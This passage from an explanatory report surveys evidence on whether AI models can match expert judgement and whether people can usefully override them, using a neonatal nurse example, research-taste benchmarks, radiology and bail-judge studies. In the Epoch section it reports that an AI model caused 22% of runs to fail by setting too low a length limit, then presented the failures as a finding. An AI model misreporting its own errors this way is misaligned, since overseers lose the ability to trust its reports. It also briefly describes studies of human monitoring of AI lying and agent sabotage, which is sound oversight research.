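or about 5 percentage points. The true score could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the result barely excludes guessing. The uncertainty is greater still because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of them as many as ten times. Picking the best of 19 models also favours a lucky one. If every model had arbitrary but fixed preferences, the winner would reach 60% about two times in five.

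Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's score was not just luck. The score rose from 48% to 60% when the model reasoned more before answering, and from 46% to 58% in a separate version of the test where the model scored one proposal at a time. The evidence is stronger for the gap between the model and the researchers than for the model's lead over guessing. That gap is 17 points, about two and a half times its standard error.

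A model could score higher than the researchers' 77% agreement, for the same reason that one could score higher than the nurses' agreement. If the researchers share an underlying view, and each matches it equally often with independent errors, then 77% agreement means that each matches it about 87% of the time. A model that had learned the shared view perfectly would also score about 87%.

None of the other 18 models scored clearly better than guessing. The lowest score, about 41%, may also be due to chance, because with so few pairs a score must fall below about 40% before chance becomes unlikely.

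The models struggled partly because they judged some proposals by the wrong standard. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

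A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. This criticism is fair if the test is meant to measure considered judgement, but less serious if the aim is to capture a quick first impression. Still, 17% of the researchers' disagreements came from one of them misreading the proposal, so more time would at least have given the models better labels to match.

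Models look much stronger where researchers can measure the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested them on designing experiments. In each of eight open-ended tasks from AI research, a model or a human expert chose the experiments and the same AI program carried them out, so coding skill could not affect the comparison. The score depends on how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. There were 24 experts, so the human baseline was usually the best of about three attempts. Neither the model nor the experts chose the problem, and choosing problems is the part of taste that TASTE comes closest to measuring.

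*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested study design separately from the importance of the question. In the test, 19 models read summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, and proposed studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost every new model from OpenAI and Anthropic since January 2026 did better than Snyder on design. Graders still mostly favoured Snyder on the importance of the question.

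The result on questions is hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about them. Graders can favour Snyder on average and still disagree about particular pairs. A model trained to predict one grader's choices would then have very little to learn from the others. Hall and Myers raise the possibility that the quality of a research question in their field is not a well-defined target. If so, no model could do much better than guessing on this part of the test.

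The research group Epoch AI graded models as it would grade its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

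*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six newer models given the test in November met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Tasks from one organisation are a narrow sample, but the results show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short in work that experts judge.

Together, these tests suggest that models have more trouble with judgements that can't be scored against a measurable result. When there is such a result, developers can train a model against it, and the model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. But part of the difference comes from the tests themselves, because disagreement between experts limits scores on TASTE, and measured results have no such limit.

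### How a model can outperform its teachers

A model that learns only from people can become better than any of them. Suppose three nurses are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a hospital trains a model on all their labels. For each kind of case, the model learns what share of the labels are "infected". If it answered at random in those proportions, it would be right 80% of the time, the average of the three. If it always gives the more common answer, this amounts to a majority vote. If the nurses make mistakes independently, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, well above the average nurse but barely above the best.

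Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that the random version can never beat the best teacher when all the teachers contribute equally to every kind of case. To get the majority vote from a language model, a developer lowers its "temperature", written τ, which controls how strongly it favours its most likely answer. The usual rule turns a probability pᵢ into

pᵢ^(1/τ) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/τ).

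If three chess moves have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.1 the first move has a probability of about 0.90, and at 0.001 the model practically always plays it.

The researchers tested this on games from the online chess site Lichess. They trained three networks, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained each network to predict the next move from the written list of earlier moves, without giving it a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then had each network play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating.

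At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first network therefore gained about 500 points over its strongest training players, a lead that should earn it about 95% of the points against them. At higher temperatures, the networks did not outperform the players they were trained on. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions in which the better move mattered a great deal. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, but different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most of the blunders.

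The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data, because a vote helps only when the players make different mistakes. They also show that a model can in principle surpass a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random, which is why a model of one inconsistent psychologist could beat that psychologist in Goldberg's study.

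Later work describes two more routes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text that simulated experts wrote about an invented world. Having invented the world, the researchers knew exactly which facts each expert had right. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

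Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, in which case the majority is wrong. A model can still do better than every teacher if each one mostly speaks about what they know. With two teachers, the one who is better at a given kind of case must tend to supply more examples of it. A hospital could arrange this by having a nurse who specialises in bowel disease label most of the bowel cases. If it instead split every kind of case equally among all its nurses, those who shared a mistake could outvote the specialist, and the benefit would be lost.

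The remaining route is to combine facts that no single expert has put together. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born, a model trained on both might work out where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could. This works only if the model has learned the facts in a form it can reuse, so it is less certain than a vote.

None of these routes removes a mistake that all the teachers make and no other data correct. If every nurse overlooks an early form of infection, training on more nurses' judgments makes the model more confident that those infants are healthy. Measuring how often the model agrees with the nurses would not reveal this mistake, and it could also hide an improvement. If combining the judgments of five nurses who are each right 80% of the time made the model right 94% of the time, it would still agree with a sixth,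 equally accurate nurse on only about 77% of cases.

### Evidence of intuition rather than imitation

A model can match an expert's answers by picking up surface habits. Novice tutors who opened with "Great job" sounded more like expert teachers without clearly becoming more useful. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher liked. That could raise agreement with those researchers, but it would not help the models judge a new technique.

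The most informative cases are those where the expert departs from any simple rule. The hospital can fit a weighted sum of the signs to a nurse's ratings, then subtract its predictions from both her ratings and the model's on new infants. If the two sets of differences are unrelated, the model has learned little about her judgement beyond the weighted sum. If they rise and fall together, it has learned something more, and the hospital should then check whether the differences also track the blood test results, because a nurse's consistent departures from the weighted sum may be a skill or a bad habit.

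Editing a case can show what the model responds to. Suppose two signs mean little separately but indicate infection together. The model's estimate might be 5% with neither sign, 8% with either one and 60% with both. A model that only added a fixed amount for each sign could not produce these estimates. Reordering or rewording the notes, however, should not change the estimate. The models in TASTE often failed this kind of check. Reversing the order of two proposals changed their stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points.

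A model that passes these tests may still not judge as the expert does. The neural network that predicted knee pain found signs in X-rays that the radiologists' grade left out, which made it more useful than a copy of the grade, but it did not reproduce anyone's intuition. Yuan's objection also still applies, because tests of behaviour cannot show that a model and an expert reason alike. But a hospital needs little more than evidence that the model's answers depend on the same features as the expert's and remain accurate in new places, which these tests can provide.

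The half-second mammogram readings would allow an unusually clean test, because readers gave slightly higher ratings to images of women whose cancer was not yet visible. Researchers could train a model on readers' first impressions of other women's mammograms, apply it to such early images, and check its ratings against the later diagnoses. The effect in people was small, so the test would need many images. But if the model also rated those women's images higher, across hospitals and scanners, it would have learned something that no reader could have described.

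## Estimating whether a person can improve the model's decisions

Once the hospital knows how accurate its model is, it has to decide whether a nurse should be able to overrule it. Comparing their overall accuracy is not enough, because a nurse who is less accurate than the model may still be right in many of the cases it gets wrong, and one who is equally accurate adds nothing if she makes the same mistakes.

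Suppose a nurse and a model judge the same 1,000 infants without seeing each other's answers, and blood tests later show who was right.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Nurse wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The nurse scores 80% and the model 85%. A perfect chooser, who picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, would score 94%. Complementarity means the two together do better than the better one alone, so here the pair must score above 85%, and it can gain at most 9 percentage points over the model.

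Nobody knows in advance which of the two is right. If the model's answer stands unless the nurse overrides it, her overrides will rescue some of the 90 cases that only she got right and lose some of the 140 that only the model got right:

correct decisions = 850 + errors rescued − right answers lost.

If she always overrides the model when they disagree, she corrects all 90 cases where only she is right and spoils all 140 where only the model is right, which brings the score back to 80%. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she corrects 45, spoils 70 and ends at 82.5%. If she overrides in 60% of the 90 cases and only 20% of the 140, she corrects 54 and spoils 28, and the score rises to 87.6%. To avoid lowering the model's score, she must be at least 140 ÷ 90, or about 1.56, times as likely to override when only she is right as when only the model is right.

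Her accuracy score does not measure this ability. When she and the model disagree, she is right only 39% of the time (90 of 230), so she should always defer to the model unless she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

The 60 shared mistakes also limit how much she can improve the model's decisions. If her mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would share only about 30 (0.2 × 0.15 × 1,000), and choosing perfectly between their answers would give 97% accuracy.

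A hospital can fill in such a table by recording the nurse's answer before she sees the model's, recording her final answer afterward, and comparing both with the blood test. A few hundred cases would be too few, as in the earlier comparison of the model with the nurse. Even with 1,000 cases, of which 54 are rescued and 28 lost, the gain of 2.6 points is uncertain by about 1.8 points.

### What experiments have found on average

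*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the typical spread of scores. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, plausibly between −0.39 and −0.07), but better than people alone (g = +0.64).

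These two results are compatible. A nurse whose score rises from 80% to 84% with the model's help does better than she did alone but still worse than the model, which scores 85%. The relevant comparison is with people working alone if the law requires a person to decide, but if the hospital can let the model decide, the nurse's score with help has to exceed the model's.

People and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both results using the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

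Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern. Suppose a nurse keeps 90% of her right answers when the model disagrees, and switches to the model's answer in 40% of the cases where only the model is right. In the table above, she ends with 710 + 81 + 56 = 847 correct decisions, just below the model's 850. If their accuracies were swapped, so that she scored 85% and the model 80%, the same habits would give her 710 + 126 + 36 = 872, well above the 850 she would get alone. A person who mostly trusts herself will tend to do better than the more accurate of the two when that is her, and worse when it is the model.

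Clinicians in several studies behaved similarly. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of the rule about rescued and lost cases and apply it to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. In the table below, an override is a case where the clinician kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

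| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
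| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

In the last three studies, the clinician and AI together did better than either alone, and correct overrides outnumbered incorrect ones. The clinicians in those studies were also slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, which fits the pattern in the meta-analysis.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the clinicians' main problem in the four failures was underreliance (rejecting right advice). The researchers instead describe these failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In all four, clinicians kept roughly 85 to 91% of their right answers, but they also kept 59 to 84% of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected. In the knee study, for example, clinicians kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched in only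 46 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They had just committed themselves to a diagnosis, which may have made them reluctant to change it, and in all four studies the AI was a simulation.

In the meta-analysis, the losses came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = +0.19). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average. Because results varied enormously between experiments and researchers chose the tasks, the average is weak evidence about any particular hospital ward.

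Its studies also end in June 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models should outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks a person's overrides tend to reduce accuracy. But people might easily catch the errors that remain.

### Tests with newer models

Two related projects from 2026 looked for complementarity on harder questions. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 online workers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On 952 test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the people's majority answer scored 49.9%. The people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%.

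The researchers then tried rules that used the people's answer when the model's confidence was low. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions, which is too small to be evidence that the rule helps. The rules kept the model's answer for 93 to 99% of the questions. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a rule based on confidence couldn't identify which answers were likely to be wrong.

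Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from adopting the model's correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

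Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test with 3,957 questions and 416 online workers. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as theirs. The comparison with one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, gives a table like the nurse's:

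| | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

The people scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%. They were often wrong about different questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the two answers on 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single party.

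The rules failed because they had no good signal of who was right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for agreement among the three people was 64%. Both signals are better than chance, but a rule that relies on them will give up many right answers for every error it fixes.

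Giving people help from the model made their answers less useful for correcting it. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. One showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The other split the question into smaller parts and filled in those the model was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with the list and to 64.5% with the smaller parts. But on questions the model had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller parts.

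Giving people the list of answers reduced the share of all questions that only the people got right from 12.7% to about 7%. Even when the right answer was on the list, people often missed it. On the questions about lying, when the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

A hospital that measured only the nurses' overall accuracy would miss this loss. It should look separately at the cases the model got wrong, because a nurse can improve on the model's answer only in those cases.

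Neither project used trained specialists, so a neonatal nurse might be much better at spotting a model's mistakes. The second project's comparison of helped and unhelped people was also not randomised, so some of the drop may have other causes. However, Shi and colleagues deliberately kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. Such tasks leave more room for people to help than most ordinary work would, which makes the lack of any gain more worrying.

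### Extra information and different mistakes

A person can be right where a model is wrong, either because she has information the model lacks or because she makes different mistakes with the same information.

The hospital can group infants by the model's risk score and check whether a nurse's judgement still separates the infected from the healthy within each group. If it does, she has information that the score leaves out, such as how limp an infant feels when she lifts it.

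*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) did this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, recruited to judge 324 past chest X-ray cases. Everyone saw the X-ray and, depending on the condition, the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The reference answer was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had also seen the history.

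The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet the radiologists had something to contribute, because among patients with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition. Seeing the clinical history also reduced their average error by about 4%. The researchers estimated that a statistically ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would rank a patient with the condition above one without it 88% of the time, a modest gain over 85% for the AI alone.

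A person who knows nothing the model doesn't can still improve its decisions if the two make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that in one set of questions about hidden sabotage by AI agents, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage buried in routine operations. A second model would have been a less valuable checker. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model.

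The overlap matters even more when a person does not know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a forecaster who wants to adjust her own prediction using the AI's and be sure of improving it on average. In their basic model, where errors follow a bell curve, she can do this only if

γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in her predictions that is noise. Covariance measures how strongly two things rise and fall together. If δ is 0.5 and n is 0.2, γ has to be below 0.1.

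If the errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and any AI that she knows to be even slightly informative can help her. If the errors overlap, either the AI has to be better or she has to be worse before she can safely use its advice. When Byun and Wilder compared real predictions by people and language models, the errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

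A nurse who checks a model trained on her own labels is in this harder position, because the model tends to repeat her consistent mistakes. She is therefore most likely to improve its decisions by using information that the model doesn't have.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists had useful information, but showing them the AI's predictions did not reduce their average error. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they took slightly longer over each case. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain.

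Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Odds are the chance that a patient has a condition divided by the chance that the patient does not. The researchers describe each radiologist's final estimate as

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds),

where "own odds" are the radiologist's odds before seeing the AI, and the "AI factor" is the number by which the AI's prediction multiplies the odds. For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the AI factor allows for what the radiologist already knows. In the version that best fitted the data, d was 0.87 and b only 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. They also behaved as if its evidence were independent of their own, although both had looked at the same X-ray. This second mistake is called correlation neglect.

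The example of the nurse and her model can show how the two mistakes interact. Suppose 5% of infants are infected, so the odds of infection are 1 to 19. The nurse sees a sign that multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the chance of infection to 24%. The model then gives a warning that, on its own, would also multiply the odds by 6.

- If the model has reacted to the same sign, its warning adds nothing and the chance is still 24%.
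- If it has reacted to a separate, independent sign, the odds become 36 to 19 and the chance is 65%.

A nurse who ignores the overlap but gives the warning a weight of 0.26 will multiply her odds by about 1.6 and arrive at 33% in both situations, which is too high in the first and much too low in the second. Telling her to trust the model more would improve her judgement in the second situation but make it worse in the first.

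Correlation neglect can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that prediction is a reason for more concern. But suppose a radiologist has seen the same shadow on the X-ray and already thinks the chance is 60%. The radiologist should perhaps lower that estimate, because the AI's 30% suggests the shadow is less typical than it looked.

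In about 25% of the readings, ignoring the overlap still pointed radiologists in the right direction without exaggerating the evidence, and the AI reduced their error by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about 22%, ignoring the overlap pointed them in the wrong direction, and their error rose by 0.043. In the remaining 54%, the direction was right but the evidence looked stronger than it was, and their error rose by 0.033. Weighted by how common they are, these changes cancel almost exactly, leaving the average error nearly unchanged.

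The evidence for this explanation is good because the same radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, and simpler explanations did not account for the harm done by uncertain predictions. But the reference answer was an expert opinion rather than an outcome, and the radiologists had only a short introduction to this AI. With more practice, they might have learned when to rely on it. Given how these radiologists used the AI, the researchers calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

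Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn correlation neglect into a more general theory. They split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of the new information − cost of misusing it.

The first part measures only what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, so even an accurate AI has almost no value as an adviser if it repeats what she already knows. The second part is the harm done when she combines the AI's information with her own badly. If she neglects correlation, this harm depends on how much of the AI's information she already has.

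If the overlap is low, even a weak AI helps her. If it is intermediate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, because double counting harms them more than the little she learns improves them, and only a stronger AI helps. If the overlap is high, using the AI's advice is never worthwhile. It is then best for the person to decide alone while the AI is weak, and for the AI to decide alone once it is strong enough.

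In this theory, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone at every level of overlap. This assumes that people never learn to use the advice better, and that the AI draws on a fixed pool of information, so the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves. A hospital can change both conditions. It can tell nurses which signs the model uses, so they know when its warning repeats their own observation. It can also give the model data that nurses rarely look at, such as small changes in heart rate over many hours. Nobody has tested the theory's exact thresholds on a real ward, but the theory is a useful warning about a model trained on nurses' labels, which probably overlaps heavily with the nurses it advises.

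### Judges who override an algorithm

The experiments so far took place outside ordinary work, and mistakes in them had no consequences for anyone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real decisions by 62 bail judges in a large US city, covering 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, an algorithm estimated the risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention, which the judge was free to ignore. The judges went against the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

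A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct regardless of her skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is the same problem the hospital has with untested infants. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups. So the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to the point where everyone is released.

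The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The main result changed little when the researchers counted only new crimes or weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just pursuing a different legal goal.

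About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But skill seemed to persist, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants. They probably did better because they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues fitted a model to the judges' own release decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed this model of themselves and the weaker judges did worse than it, so departing from their usual rule added knowledge for a few judges but noise for most. Goldberg made the same comparison between a psychologist and a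 model of the psychologist, and here both possible results occurred in the same courthouse.

A survey gave some clues about what that knowledge may be. The better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The researchers treat these explanations as suggestive. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had less chance to notice something new than a nurse who spends a whole shift with an infant.

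The hospital will find it hard to identify which nurses are like the better judges. It cannot tell from how often they override the model. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers could not reliably rate most individuals, and a neonatal ward will have far fewer infections to learn from. The hospital can start by pooling all its nurses' overrides and checking them against blood samples taken regardless of the nurse's decision. If wrong overrides outnumber right ones, the nurses' reasons may still reveal a kind of case in which they are usually right, such as infants who feel limp when lifted. The hospital could then keep the override for those cases and test it on new infants. These counts would come almost entirely from ordinary days, so they would not show how the nurses respond when the model suddenly fails.

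## Dividing the decision between person and model

If the nurses' overrides lower the model's accuracy, the hospital can change how it combines their judgements with the model's. It can show the nurse the model's answer and let her decide. It can collect the two answers separately, then either take a weighted average or call a second nurse when they differ. It can also let the model decide most cases and pass the rest to a nurse. Accuracy can differ between these arrangements, even with the same nurses and model, because the nurse has a different job in each.

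### The model as advisor

With AI as advisor, the model recommends and a person makes the final decision. This is the most common arrangement. Its advantages are that one identifiable person is responsible, she can use facts the model lacks, and each case takes only one person's time.

The drawback is that the nurse has to judge the model as well as the infant, and people do this badly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets and found that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, the nurse in the earlier 1,000-case table would adopt the model's answer in about 48 of the 140 cases where only the model was right, and keep her own in 72 of the 90 where only she was right. Together they would score 83%, better than her 80% but worse than the model's 85%.

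Training the model to be strongest where the nurse is weakest can make her trust it less. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that a person ignores advice when she is confident, and that her trust depends on how often the AI agrees with her in those cases, so if it contradicts her in 30% of them, she follows it only 70% of the time when she is unsure. The paper proposes switching between two models, one trained to agree with her where she is confident and one trained to be accurate where she is not. This raised accuracy by up to 9%, but the tests simulated people's reactions to the advice. On a ward it would also have a serious drawback, because a model that agrees with a confident nurse can't warn her when she is wrong.

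### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

Under the tie-breaker rule, the nurse and the model assess the infant separately, so the nurse doesn't have to judge the model. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second nurse makes her own assessment, and her answer is final. For a yes-or-no question, this is a majority vote of two nurses and a model, except that the hospital calls the second nurse only when her vote can change the result. At least one nurse also agrees with every final decision.

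Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) set out the rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Four of them then compared it with using AI as an advisor in *Beyond AI advice*, drawing on 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

The researchers simulated the rule from judgements that people had already made without advice, so nobody in these datasets worked under it. For each case they formed every possible pair of people, kept the first person's answer if it matched the AI's, and otherwise used the second person's. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

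The tie-breaker rule was more accurate on all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.73 to 5.27. The rule required a second person in 22% of cases for judging the tone of book reviews and in 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews.

The gain came from using more of the AI's right answers. When the first person disagreed with an AI that was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as advised people switched to its answer. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, advised people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, so cases that mislead an AI evidently mislead many people too.

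The rule was therefore 10.4 points more accurate than advice on cases the AI got right and 11.9 points less accurate on cases the AI got wrong. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those differences stayed the same, the rule would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

Beating the model alone is harder. In the 1,000-case table, the nurse and the model are both right about 710 infants and disagree about 230. The model alone is right about 850, so for the rule to beat it, the second nurse has to be right in more than 140 of the 230 disagreements, or 61%. If she were right in 80% of them, the rule would score 89.4%. But the infants a nurse and a model disagree about are probably harder to judge than average. At the rates that Berger and colleagues found, she would be right about 99 of the 140 infants the model got right and 42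 of the 90 it got wrong. The rule would then score 85.2%, about the same as the model's 85%.

The actual results were similarly mixed. Where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI that judged hotel reviews was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

The results depend heavily on who breaks the tie. When the tie-breaker was one of the best performers in that role, even strong first judges did 5.6 points better than they would have with AI advice, and weak ones did 17 points better. With a weak tie-breaker, first judges at every level did 1 to 3.3 points worse than with advice. A hospital should therefore have ties broken by its most accurate nurses, who would see only the disputed cases.

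The comparison favours the rule in one respect, because the rule used between 1.22 and 1.49 people per case while each advised person worked alone. Real nurses might also behave differently from the simulated ones. The first nurse might take less care if she knew a colleague would settle any dispute, and the second would know that every infant sent to her was a disputed case.

### Averaging the two judgements

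A tie-breaker's vote counts the same whether she is certain or guessing. Statistical averaging makes use of this difference. The nurse and the model each give a probability of infection, and a formula combines them:

log(combined odds) = a + w₁ × log(nurse's odds) + w₂ × log(model's odds).

A program finds the constant a and the two weights from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a is 0, the nurse's weight is 0.4 and the model's is 0.8. If the nurse estimates a 30% chance that an infant has an infection and the model estimates 80%, the combined estimate is 68%. It is closer to the model's estimate because the model has been more reliable.

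A team led by Felipe Yáñez tested a formula of this kind. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that combined judgements can outperform both people and AI, even on tasks where the AI is already better. This requires that confidence be a reasonable guide to accuracy for both people and the AI, and that different cases be difficult for each. For the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied, an ideal combination would have added about 3 points to the AI's score.

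Averaging needs outcome data to set the weights, and the hospital must refit them whenever it changes the model. Averaging also handles rare decisive facts badly. If a nurse has seen something that makes her 99% sure of infection and the model gives 5%, the formula above produces 37%. That is high enough to justify a blood test, but a hospital that acted only above 50% would not act despite what the nurse saw. Averaging also makes it harder to say who made the decision, because neither the nurse nor the model gave the final number.

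### Deferral

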